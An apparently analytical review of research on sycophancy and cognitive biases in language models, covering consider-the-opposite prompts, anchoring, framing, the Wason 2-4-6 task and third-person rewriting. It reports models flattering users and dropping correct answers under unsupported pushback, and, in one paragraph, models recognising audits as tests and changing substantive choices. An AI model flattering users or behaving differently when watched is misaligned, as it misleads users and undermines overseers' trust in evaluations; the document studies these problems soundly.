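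Lee got a similarly disappointing result with Qwen3-4B. Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason reduced the share of right answers it abandoned only from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent.

The other remedy was the consider-the-opposite prompt, which takes the model through five steps, from the user's suggestion and its opposite to a final answer. The table gives scores on the debate questions when the user sounded certain. Scores without a remedy are averages over the four kinds of sentence.

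| Model | No remedy | Five-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

Bhalla and Gligorić report a larger drop for Claude Opus, from 1.40 to 0.02. In their full results, however, 1.40 matches only the score for commands (1.388), and the average over all four kinds of sentence is 0.45. Almost all of the effect disappears whichever starting figure is used. Gemma, the smallest of the six models, still said yes about 2.3 times as often when the user leaned toward yes.

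Claude Haiku ended at −0.374, which Bhalla and Gligorić call over-correction. But it scored about −0.35 with certain-sounding users even without the prompt, so there the prompt mostly failed to remove an existing bias. Over-correction is clearer with users who sounded less sure. With "might", the score went from 0.17 to −0.08. With "probably", it went from almost exactly zero to −0.24, so the prompt made Haiku lean against users toward whom it had been neutral on average.

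The same prompt, with its worked examples about debate questions, also reduced sycophancy on the other two datasets in most models. On the pairs of answers, however, Claude Haiku again over-corrected when users said "probably" or "certainly", and Gemma became more sycophantic when they said "probably".

A model could score well by ignoring everything the user writes, including good evidence. To check for this, Bhalla and Gligorić had Claude Sonnet write one paragraph of evidence for each side of 100 debate questions. They then asked it the questions using the five-step prompt and one of the paragraphs or neither. When the user leaned toward yes, the model said yes to 42 or 43 per cent of the questions without evidence, 57 to 59 per cent with supporting evidence and 28 to 32 per cent with opposing evidence. The pattern was the same when the user leaned toward no.

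So Claude Sonnet, at least, still responded to the evidence it read. The check covered only one of the six models, though, and Sonnet had written the evidence itself, which may have made the evidence unusually persuasive to it. The reported rates all come from the five-step prompt, so the prompt might have reduced the influence of evidence without eliminating it. The check also didn't vary the quality of the evidence, so a model that shifted just as far for a weak paragraph as for a strong one would have passed.

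### Which part of the prompt does the work

The two remedies differ in much more than considering the opposite.

| Ingredient | Be-unbiased prompt | Five-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | Yes | Yes |
| Worked examples | None | Ten |
| Text before the final answer | None | Four earlier steps |
| Question about the opposite suggestion | No | Yes |
| Question about the answer without the user's assumption | No | Yes |

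Any one or more of the last four ingredients could account for the difference. In 1980, Koriat and colleagues could rule out extra effort because volunteers who wrote only supporting reasons hardly improved. Nobody has run a similar comparison for the five-step prompt.

The worked examples are especially suspect. In all ten, the first answer goes against the user's lean, and the answer under the opposite suggestion reverses the first. The final answer agrees with the user in five examples and disagrees in the other five. Three of the five examples where the user leans toward yes end in "yes", as do three of the five where the user leans toward no, so the examples have a SWAY score of zero. A model could also score near zero by imitating this pattern, without having learned anything from imagining the opposite.

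The examples also contain little reasoning. Each step is a fixed question and a "yes" or "no" with no argument, whereas most of the experiments with people required participants to find reasons. The first step, as printed in the appendix, always begins with the statement that the user suggests the claim might be true, but in five of the ten examples the user suggests the opposite. If the models received this wording, half of the examples asked them to reverse a view the user had not suggested. It would then be hard to credit the prompt's success to careful reasoning about the user's suggestion.

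Examples can reduce sycophancy on their own. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models three or eight examples in which a user suggests a wrong answer and the assistant reasons its way to the right one. This reduced sycophancy by 13.4 percentage points on average, more than any of the existing methods they compared it with. None of the examples asked what the answer would be if the user had suggested something else. Because the examples included written reasoning, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing examples from that of thinking step by step.

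Extra room to write seems less likely to be the whole explanation. In Lee's experiments, the share of right answers that models abandoned changed by between −0.4 and +5.2 points when they wrote longer replies. The models corrected many more of their mistakes, but they did not become more resistant to an unsupported challenge. However, Lee tested small models and challenged them after they had answered, whereas Bhalla and Gligorić's users gave their opinion along with the question.

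*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports tests of Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek models in which a user stated an incorrect belief. The researchers added an instruction against sycophancy, with thinking mode on or off. In several settings, the instruction reduced how often models switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But some models also switched from correct answers to uncertain ones more often.

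Thinking mode made that retreat less common in all three models, but it did not consistently protect against the user's error. When the researchers added the instruction, more of Qwen's and Doubao's previously correct answers became wrong with thinking mode on than with it off, while fewer of DeepSeek's did. A plain instruction with plenty of reasoning is therefore not a dependable substitute for the five-step prompt, though the comparison is loose because these were factual questions and different models.

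A direct test would not be difficult, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers could keep the ten questions, the instruction against sycophancy and the length of the replies the same, and change only the second step. One group of prompts would ask the model what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and another would ask it to restate the question. A third would replace all five steps with ordinary reasoning. If only the prompts with the opposite suggestion brought scores close to zero, researchers could attribute the result to that step.

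### Consistent answers and correct answers

Even if the opposite-premise step is what works, a score near zero doesn't mean that the answers are right. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer, one model might ignore the user and get 30 of the 50 right in each half. It says yes 50 times whichever way the user leans, so S is zero, but its accuracy is 60 per cent. Another model might get 90 questions right and follow the user on the ten it finds hardest, where the user is always wrong. It says yes 60 times when pushed toward yes and 40 times when pushed toward no, so S ≈ 0.18.

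For the numbers to fit, those ten questions must change with the user's lean, from ten "no" questions in one case to ten "yes" questions in the other. The more sycophantic model is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, so anyone who wanted correct answers would choose it.

A score of zero doesn't even guarantee that individual answers are consistent, because S compares two totals and changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a model followed the user on 30 questions and went against the user on 30 others, the totals could be equal although 60 answers depended on the user's opinion. Bhalla and Gligorić checked that models were not giving the same answer to every question. With the five-step prompt and users who said "might", Claude Sonnet answered yes to 58.5 per cent of the debate questions and Claude Haiku to 53.5 per cent. But a model that answered at random would also have produced a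 balanced mix and a score near zero.

Other ways of making models less agreeable can also reduce their correct responses. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, altered a model's internal activity in a direction meant to reduce sycophancy. Before this change, the model showed sycophantic agreement 93 per cent of the time when the user wrote casually and 5 per cent when the wording was neutral. With neutral wording, the change thus had little sycophancy to remove, but it reduced the model's agreement with correct factual claims by 30 per cent. When Lee tried a similar technique on Qwen3-4B, the model no longer abandoned any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and accuracy stayed the same.

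*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of sycophancy that would avoid some of these problems. A reply counts as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the answer gets worse as a result. SWAY measures the shift but not whether the answer gets worse. For questions with known answers, researchers could add an accuracy score.

Answers to moral questions can't be checked as easily. The Reddit posts come with verdicts from other readers, but Bhalla and Gligorić used these only to select equal numbers of posts on each side. Scoring models against the verdicts would measure agreement with the majority of a forum, which may be wrong. In the quarrel over the loan, a model that blames the sister whichever way the user leans is consistent, but the word "ambushed" may have influenced it both times.

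A fair judge should probably also give the user's opinion some weight. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who behaved badly in a quarrel say they are certain they were in the wrong, and 10 per cent of people who behaved well say the same. If the brother says he is certain he was in the wrong, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a judge who started at even odds should become 75 per cent confident that he was. His opinion can be evidence because he was at the dinner and may know things he left out of his message. For a bystander's opinion on a debate question, the ratio would usually be much closer to 1, so the ideal score would be much closer to zero.

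### Sycophancy in newer models

Anthropic has since replaced the Claude models tested in the SWAY experiments with several newer ones, and nobody appears to have published SWAY scores for those. Developers report on sycophancy in the system cards they publish with new models, but they use their own measures. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The term appears to mean replies that discourage users more than the facts warrant, which would be a form of over-correction.

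Independent evidence is less encouraging. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that every configuration became less accurate when a user added a wrong answer and a justification to problems with known solutions. Gemini 3 Flash held up best. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the strongest without the suggestion but became highly vulnerable to it when another model had written the justification. Some of the decline may not be sycophancy in the strict sense, because a plausible argument, even a wrong one, gives a model something new to consider.

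*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. But three weaknesses grew, including the tendency to agree with the user.

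Part of the disagreement may come from how developers test their models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary, describes Anthropic's main broad test of alignment. One model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. The tested model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 per cent. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether audit scores are too favourable.

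Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 38 per cent for conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent for those about relationships. The criteria included whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to an idea's merit. The classifier did not compare Claude's replies with what Claude would have written to a user who took the other side, so it may have counted some deserved agreement as sycophancy and missed flattery that sounded like frank advice.

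## Experiments on models' hypotheses, estimates and framed choices

When the user has expressed no opinion, considering the opposite can help a model only if it does more than offset the user's influence. The best test so far uses a number puzzle from 1960, in which the model has only its own guess to overcome. Most experiments on anchors and wording tried other remedies.

### A puzzle about three numbers

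In the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, an experimenter has a rule in mind for sequences of three numbers and says that 2-4-6 fits it. Players propose other sequences, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they think they know it. The rule is that the numbers increase.

Most players start with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers going up by two". Someone who tests this guess with 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24 will hear "yes" both times, and could go on like this forever without finding the mistake. The player can find it only by trying a set that doesn't fit the guess. A better game might go like this:

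| Set proposed | How it differs from 2-4-6 | Answer | What the player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Larger numbers | Yes | The guess survives, but so do many other rules |
| 3-5-7 | Odd, not even | Yes | The numbers need not be even |
| 2-4-10 | Unequal gaps | Yes | The gaps need not be two |
| 6-4-2 | Falling, not rising | No | The order matters |

Wason measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that contradicted a player's current guess by the number that fitted it. According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), six of his 29 players got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 got it eventually. The ratio averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the rest.

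### Two changes that help people

One successful variant, called Dual-Goal, asks players to find two rules. Sets that fit the original rule are called DAX and all others MED, so an answer of "MED" gives the player an example of the second rule and is not just a failure. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, put success at about 20 per cent in the standard task and over 60 per cent in Dual-Goal.

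The other variant is Think-in-Opposites. In *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023) taught it with shapes to avoid giving away anything about numbers. If three shapes that fit a rule all have straight sides, a player should try three with curved sides. If those fit too, straightness is irrelevant, and the player moves on to another property.

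Of the 60 people who had this training, 78 per cent found the rule within three attempts, compared with 37 per cent of the 60 who had none. The difference was largest at the first attempt, when 27 trained people and three untrained people succeeded. At some point, 95 per cent of the trained people tried a falling set, compared with 60 per cent of the others.

The training also made people list the properties of 2-4-6, which might have been enough by itself. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, therefore added a group that listed properties without looking for their opposites. Only 38 per cent of that group succeeded. The comparison is useful but not quite fair, because this group was told to build each new set from a property they had listed, which steers people toward sets that fit their guess.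 The success rates of the other two groups are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so the two papers may share data.

The opposite has to concern the relevant property. Branchini and colleagues describe another Dual-Goal experiment by Gale and Ball, in which players received one MED example at the start. About 75 per cent succeeded when the example was 6-4-2, which reverses only the order, compared with about 34 per cent for 9-8-1, which also has unequal gaps, and about 20 per cent for 4-4-4. The standard puzzle suits the strategy well because "rising" has an obvious opposite, unlike a guess that the numbers come from the Fibonacci series.

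Thinking in opposites is related to the 1984 instruction but differs from it. Lord, Lepper and Preston's participants imagined a different result and then judged the same study again. Wason's players reverse a feature of an example and get an answer from the experimenter, so they can find out they were wrong without relying on their own judgment.

### The same puzzle for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues gave the puzzle to eight models. They ran three of these, all from the Qwen3 family, with thinking mode on and off, which made eleven settings. Each setting played 80 games of 45 rounds. In every round the model stated its guess at the hidden rule, proposed a set and learned whether the set fitted the rule. Another model turned each guess into a short computer program, which checked whether the proposed set fitted the guess.

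There were 16 hidden rules, and each starting set fitted four of them. For example, 79-43-31 fits "all prime", "at least one prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing order". A model that first guesses "prime numbers in falling order" has to find out which part of that guess, if any, belongs to the hidden rule.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt instructed the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a set that was opposite in that respect and test it. It also explained how to interpret the answer and recommended testing sets that contradict the current idea as well as sets that confirm it. The Dual-Goal prompt instructed the model to give a DAX rule and a MED rule in each round. The table shows the average share of games in which the model named the right rule.

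| Settings | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking mode | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42 to 56 per cent, matches the average of the two prompts in the six thinking settings. Over all eleven settings, the rise is smaller, from about 32 to 39 per cent. The gains also varied between models. With thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-32B from 41 to 61 per cent, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest player, only from 73 to 78. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less correction.

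Without thinking mode, some models made no use of their tests, so advice about which evidence to seek was of little use to them. GPT-4o won 11 per cent of its games with the ordinary prompt, and in each of those it had named the rule before testing anything. The Dual-Goal prompt reduced Qwen3-32B's success without thinking mode from 33 to 10 per cent, and all of the remaining wins were also first guesses.

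One likely reason is that the models had little space to reason in these settings, where they wrote only a one-line guess or test, usually between six and 25 tokens. With thinking mode they wrote roughly a thousand tokens or more per turn, which left room to work through the features of an example. Similarly, Lee found that when users challenged a model's answer, the Qwen models gained from the challenge only if they could write a long reply.

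Longer reasoning may explain some of the prompts' benefit, but two results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Qwen3-14B wrote an average of 1,192 tokens per turn with the Dual-Goal prompt and 1,179 with the ordinary one, yet its success rate rose from 34 to 58 per cent. QwQ-32B wrote less with Think-in-Opposites and still improved from 50 to 59 per cent.

It is less clear that considering opposites caused the improvement, because any concrete advice on how to choose a test might have helped. Jhaveri and colleagues tested neither an instruction to be unbiased, such as a warning against confirmation bias, nor a prompt that only asked the model to list features.

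The scoring was also lenient. A model won if any of its guesses during the game was right, even if it dropped the right rule a round later. It got no feedback on its guesses, and it could win without identifying which one was right. A prompt that makes a model's guesses more varied could therefore raise this score without making the model any better at recognising the right rule.

### Whether contradicting the guess is what helps

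Both prompts usually made models propose more sets that contradicted their guesses, and settings with a higher ratio of contradicting to fitting sets tended to win more games. The ratio may not explain the success, however, since turning on thinking mode lowered it.

| Model, ordinary prompt | Success, thinking off | Success, thinking on | Ratio, thinking off | Ratio, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
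| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All three models found more rules with thinking mode, but they contradicted their own guesses much less often, so thinking mode didn't reduce confirmation bias as Wason measured it.

A low ratio isn't always a fault. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy, a habit of testing cases that one expects to fit one's guess. This works badly when the guess is narrower than the rule, as in Wason's puzzle, but well when the guess is too broad. Suppose the hidden rule is "even numbers going up by two" and the player guesses "rising numbers". The set 1-5-9 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes the guess. The set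 9-5-1 doesn't fit the guess and also gets a "no", as the player expected, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their rules are generally broad. Many are, such as "at least one odd number", but others are very narrow, such as "all cube numbers" or "all end with 1". The Dual-Goal prompt raised average success in the thinking settings from 14 to 72 per cent for rules about positive and negative numbers. For rules about properties such as being prime or a cube, it lowered success in four of the six settings. That group includes both narrow and broad rules, so this is only weak evidence that contradicting tests help less when the rule is narrow.

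A smaller experiment separates choosing good tests from thinking of possible rules. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of candidate rules and said that all were equally likely. There were twelve possible rules for each starting set, and the model had four tests and five guesses. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 16 possibilities, so well-chosen tests could in principle have identified the rule in most of these games.

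With this list, Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success stayed at 79 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the ratio rose from 1.00 to 2.05 and success from 77 to 79 per cent. Only the smallest model's success improved noticeably, from 69 to 78 per cent. So extra contradicting tests barely helped the larger models once they had the alternatives.

I think part of the benefit in the ordinary game probably comes simply from thinking of other rules. Hirt and Markman reached a similar conclusion about people, who became less biased after explaining any plausible alternative, whether or not it was the opposite. But each game allowed only four tests, which also left less time for a better strategy to help.

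### Training a model to test the opposite

A prompt has to be included every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the habit into the models themselves. They recorded a model's reasoning and proposed tests while it followed the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained the same model to produce those responses when given only the ordinary prompt. The training used 72,000 such turns, from rules that did not appear in the final test.

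On the number puzzle, the trained Qwen3-32B won 64 per cent of its games without the special prompt, up from 41 per cent. Qwen3-8B rose from 21 to 35 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. When Qwen3-8B was trained on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites responses instead, it reached 59 per cent, compared with 44 per cent when it was trained on the larger model's ordinary responses. Thinking in opposites therefore seems to have helped beyond the benefit of a stronger teacher.

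The researchers then gave the models two tasks that they had not trained on. One was the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", and a machine turns on when the right combination of blickets is on it. The model has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs all of them, at least one or exactly one. The other task was competition mathematics, in which the researchers told the model when its answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times.

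| Task | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blicket test | 32% | 34% | 57% | 77% |
| AIME 2025 problems | 33% | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| Beyond AIME problems | 30% | 40% | 52% | 54% |

These figures are for models trained on their own responses. The only statistically significant changes were the larger model's gain on the Blicket test and the smaller model's gains in mathematics. The larger model may have had little room to improve in mathematics. It is less clear why the smaller one, which hardly improved at finding blickets, learned to correct its mistakes in algebra.

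The mathematics result is also limited, because the model was told that its answer was wrong before each new attempt and never had to judge this for itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would also give up right answers too easily, which was the main danger when users challenged models without giving a reason. Comparing the trained model with one trained on its own ordinary responses to the puzzle would help check whether the gain comes from the extra practice.

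### Numbers that pull an estimate

Anchoring is closer to the earlier experiments with people, since Mussweiler and colleagues found that car experts' estimates depended much less on a suggested price when the experts gave reasons against it. Models are also prone to anchoring, but the main tests of remedies didn't ask them to give such reasons.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, took 62 questions from an online prediction game. One asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The model learned that it had been 68°F a week earlier, and in some runs it also saw a forecast of either 60 or 76 from someone at the game. The researchers measured the pull of such numbers with the anchoring index:

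A = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means answers move as far as the anchors do. GPT-4 averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions. Mussweiler's car experts scored 0.47 normally and 0.16 after giving reasons against the anchor price, using the same formula but with averages instead of medians.

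For the twelve questions with forecasts of this kind, Lou and Sun tried four prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked the models to reason step by step, state general principles first, reflect on their answer and correct it, or ignore the forecast. None of the prompts made a clear difference. On one question where the two forecasts were 8 apart, GPT-4's average answers differed by 7.5 without any of these prompts and by 8 when it was told to ignore the forecast.

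Following a forecast isn't always a mistake. The researchers describe these forecasts as expert opinions, and someone who knows little about next Sunday's weather may be right to trust an expert. But a model that still follows the forecast after being told to ignore it is failing to do what the user asked.

The fifth remedy was to show GPT-4 both forecasts at once. The table gives its average answers to four of the questions. In the single-forecast columns, GPT-4 also reasoned step by step.

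| Question | No forecast | First forecast only | Second forecast only | Halfway between those two | Both forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68 | 75.7 | 60.9 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| 12 | 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,216 | 3,078 |
| 11 | 16 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 22 |
| 16 | 6 | 9 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 10 |

On eight of the twelve questions, including 8 and 12, the two forecasts shifted GPT-4's answer in opposite directions, and showing both brought it back to the answer it gave without a forecast. On the other four, including 11 and 16, both forecasts shifted the answer in the same direction, and showing both left it far from the original.

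GPT-4 seems to have answered roughly midway between the two anchors. That removes the bias when the anchors happen to lie on either side of the unbiased answer, but to choose a suitable second anchor, the user must already have some idea of the answer. The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy, because the benchmark was GPT-4's own answer and not the actual temperature or price.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on 100 new questions. Sixty of them began with a comparison between the answer and a number, as in "How many fjords are there in Norway? Is it higher or lower than 2500?" In the other 40, the number was unrelated to the question. For instance, a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 114 came before a request to estimate the weight of a pelican.

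Between 22 and 61 per cent of the questions showed a clear effect, depending on the model. The two models that reason at length had the lowest rates, at 22 and 25 per cent, but GPT-4o's rate was only slightly higher, at 27 per cent. The researchers then tried several remedies on two small models.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, questions affected | Qwen2.5-7B, questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
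| Request to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Extra turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Set a standard, then rethink | 24.7% | 40.8% |

No remedy eliminated the effect. The last one, which made the model set a standard for its judgment before answering, helped Llama the most. It made no overall difference for Qwen, because a drop on fjord-type questions was offset by a rise from 35 to 50 per cent on pelican-type questions. Both models did worse with the extra turn, which resembles Hills's "could you be wrong?"

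Some of these increases may not be due to anchoring. For questions like the pelican one, Huang and colleagues measured how far an answer moved in either direction when the irrelevant number was present. A remedy that made the model reconsider its estimate and move away from 114 could therefore count as a stronger effect.

Neither study had models consider why the anchor might be too high or too low, so the results don't show that considering the opposite fails against anchoring in models. They do show that careful thought in general is a poor substitute for it, as earlier researchers had found with people.

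### Choices that change with the wording

Evidence on framing in models is thinner. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to choose between two stocks, A and B, but described only B. When they described B as making a profit 70 per cent of the time, GPT-4o strongly preferred it. When they described B as making a loss 30 per cent of the time, GPT-4o preferred A. When they varied the percentage, GPT-4o rejected B at every loss rate above zero, choosing a stock it knew nothing about even over one that rarely lost money.

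This is a single question with no right answer, and the two versions aren't quite equivalent, since a stock can also break even. Shaikh and colleagues did not try a remedy, but considering the opposite looks well suited to the problem. A model given "a loss 30 per cent of the time" can work out the other version by itself and check whether it would make the same choice. In the quarrel over the loan, by contrast, it would have to invent the sister's side.

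Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested two short instructions adapted from crowdsourcing, where many online workers label data for pay. One names a bias and asks the model to be aware of it, so it is an instruction to be unbiased, though more specific than most. The other asks the model to answer as most people would. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared pairs of written answers while the researchers varied something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers or a claim that 80 per cent of people preferred one.

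The warning worked best against the claim about popularity. It reduced the share of comparisons in which GPT-3.5 chose whichever answer was said to be popular from 52 to 26 per cent. For GPT-4 the share fell from 21 to 14 per cent. Asking GPT-3.5 to answer as most people would raised its share to 96 per cent, as might be expected, since the prompt already included a claim about what most people thought.

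The warning did little to reduce the effect of answer order. Without it, GPT-4 chose the first answer regardless of content in 6.2 per cent of comparisons and the second in 9.0 per cent. With it, these figures were 4.3 and 11.0 per cent, so the model was no more consistent overall and favoured the second answer even more. A model can learn from a warning that order matters, but not which way its own judgment is leaning. Asking it which answer it would choose if the order were reversed might reveal that, but Sumita and colleagues did not try this.

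Moral questions would be a more demanding test. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that models' answers to moral dilemmas shift with yes-or-no wording. Suppose a nurse discovers a colleague's mistake, and a user asks either "Should she report it?" or "Should she keep quiet?" A model that tends to say no will advise silence in the first case and reporting in the second. If it had to answer both questions before giving advice, the contradictory answers would at least both be in its context. But the same tendency would have produced both answers, so reversing the question wouldn't give the model a reason to prefer one of them.

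## Experiments that change the point of view or hide the user's side

To reduce the influence of the user's opinion or interest on a model's answer, researchers can change the message the model reads instead of having it compare its own answers. They have described the user in the third person, turned the user's claim into a question, and removed signs of which side of a dispute the user is on. The changes would look like this in the quarrel over the loan.

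| Change | What the model reads | What still favours the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Third person | "A man's sister ambushed him at dinner. He kept his dignity and left. He wasn't wrong, was he?" | The loaded words and the verdict he hopes for |
| Claim into question | The same story in his own words, ending "Was I wrong to leave?" | The loaded words and the fact that he is the user |
| Hidden side | His account and his sister's, headed "Person D" and "Person Q" | Only what his account says |

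The experiments suggest that these changes help most when the model that answers never sees the original message.

### Speaking as someone else, or about someone else

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8 per cent in debates. The prompt told the model that it was Andrew, an independent thinker who values honesty, and asked for Andrew's opinion. It did not describe the user in the third person. The prompt was based on distanced self-talk, a technique in which people refer to themselves by name to get some distance from their feelings.

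The researchers gave the model a position to defend in each of 100 debates. The user then disagreed four times in the same words, without giving a reason. The score is the average number of replies, out of five, for which the model held its position. A second prompt called the model an independent thinker but didn't mention Andrew, so comparing the two prompts helps show the effect of the name.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Independent thinker | Andrew |
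|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 1.10 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 2.81 | 4.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 3.27 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The 63.8 per cent matches the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, which held out for 3.19 more replies out of a possible five. The Andrew prompt made a large difference to the two weakest models in the table and almost none to the strongest, which had little room to improve.

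It is unclear how the Andrew prompt compares with an instruction to be unbiased. Hong and colleagues say that it did better in debates than a prompt telling the model to ignore the user's opinion. But the debate version of that second prompt, as printed in their appendix, doesn't tell the model to ignore the user's opinion and is identical to the "independent thinker" prompt.

*FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, objects that the user in these debates never offers a valid reason to change position, so every change counts against the model. A model that repeated itself whatever the user said would get a perfect score. The user also never makes a claim of their own, so the model has no user opinion to flatter. The Andrew prompt may therefore have made models more stubborn without improving their judgment.

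Andrew did less well in the other two parts of the test. In one, users asked questions that took a stereotype for granted, then defended it with anecdotes and supposed studies. GPT-4o resisted for 1.23 replies with the ordinary prompt, 1.78 as Andrew and 2.97 with a prompt to focus on ethical reasoning. In the other, users asked questions containing a false factual assumption, and no prompt was consistently better than the rest.

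Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, cite the Andrew result as one reason they tried rewriting the user's message instead. They had "I" changed to "someone" or "he" and gave the new version to eleven models. They then scored how often the models validated the user's feelings, gave indirect advice, and accepted the user's framing of the problem. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models did each of these things than people who had answered the same posts.

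| Posts and habit | Original message | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice: validation | 50 | 40 |
| General requests for advice: indirectness | 63 | 48 |
| General requests for advice: accepting the framing | 28 | 25 |
| Poster judged to be in the wrong: validation | 50 | 38 |
| Poster judged to be in the wrong: indirectness | 57 | 39 |
| Poster judged to be in the wrong: accepting the framing | 34 | 44 |

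The models became less soothing and more direct, but they were more likely to accept the story of someone whom Reddit readers had blamed. This makes sense if the framing is mostly in the story itself. "Someone's sister ambushed him" is as one-sided as "my sister ambushed me", and it may sound more trustworthy because it reads like an outsider's report.

A further test used 1,591 pairs of posts, each with an original whose author Reddit readers had judged not to be in the wrong and a version that GPT-4o wrote from the other party's point of view. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is speaking. On average, the models told both parties this in 48 per cent of pairs with the original wording and 54 per cent after the change to the third person. About half of the rise came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate went from 62 to 98 per cent. GPT-4o's rate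 fell from 40 to 35 per cent, while GPT-5's rose from 22 to 36 per cent.

The models often didn't treat the person in the story as a third party. In several examples, Claude was asked whether "this person" was in the wrong and replied that "you" were not. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *No Matter Who You Are*, that sycophancy depends on whether a model recognises that it is addressing someone rather than on who that person is. They trained two small models on conversations in which the label "John" marked the human's messages, then replaced John with other names. When challenged, the larger model abandoned about 55 per cent of its correct answers when the label was John and 54 per cent when it was another name.

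Sun and colleagues also altered the internal activity that a model uses to recognise an addressee. On Hong and colleagues' debate test, Gemma-2-9B normally changed its position after 3.18 turns. This fell to 2.39 turns when the researchers strengthened one such signal and rose to 3.76 when they weakened it. They didn't test third-person rewriting, but their results suggest why it might do little. After "I" is changed to "someone", the message still has a sender who is waiting for an answer.

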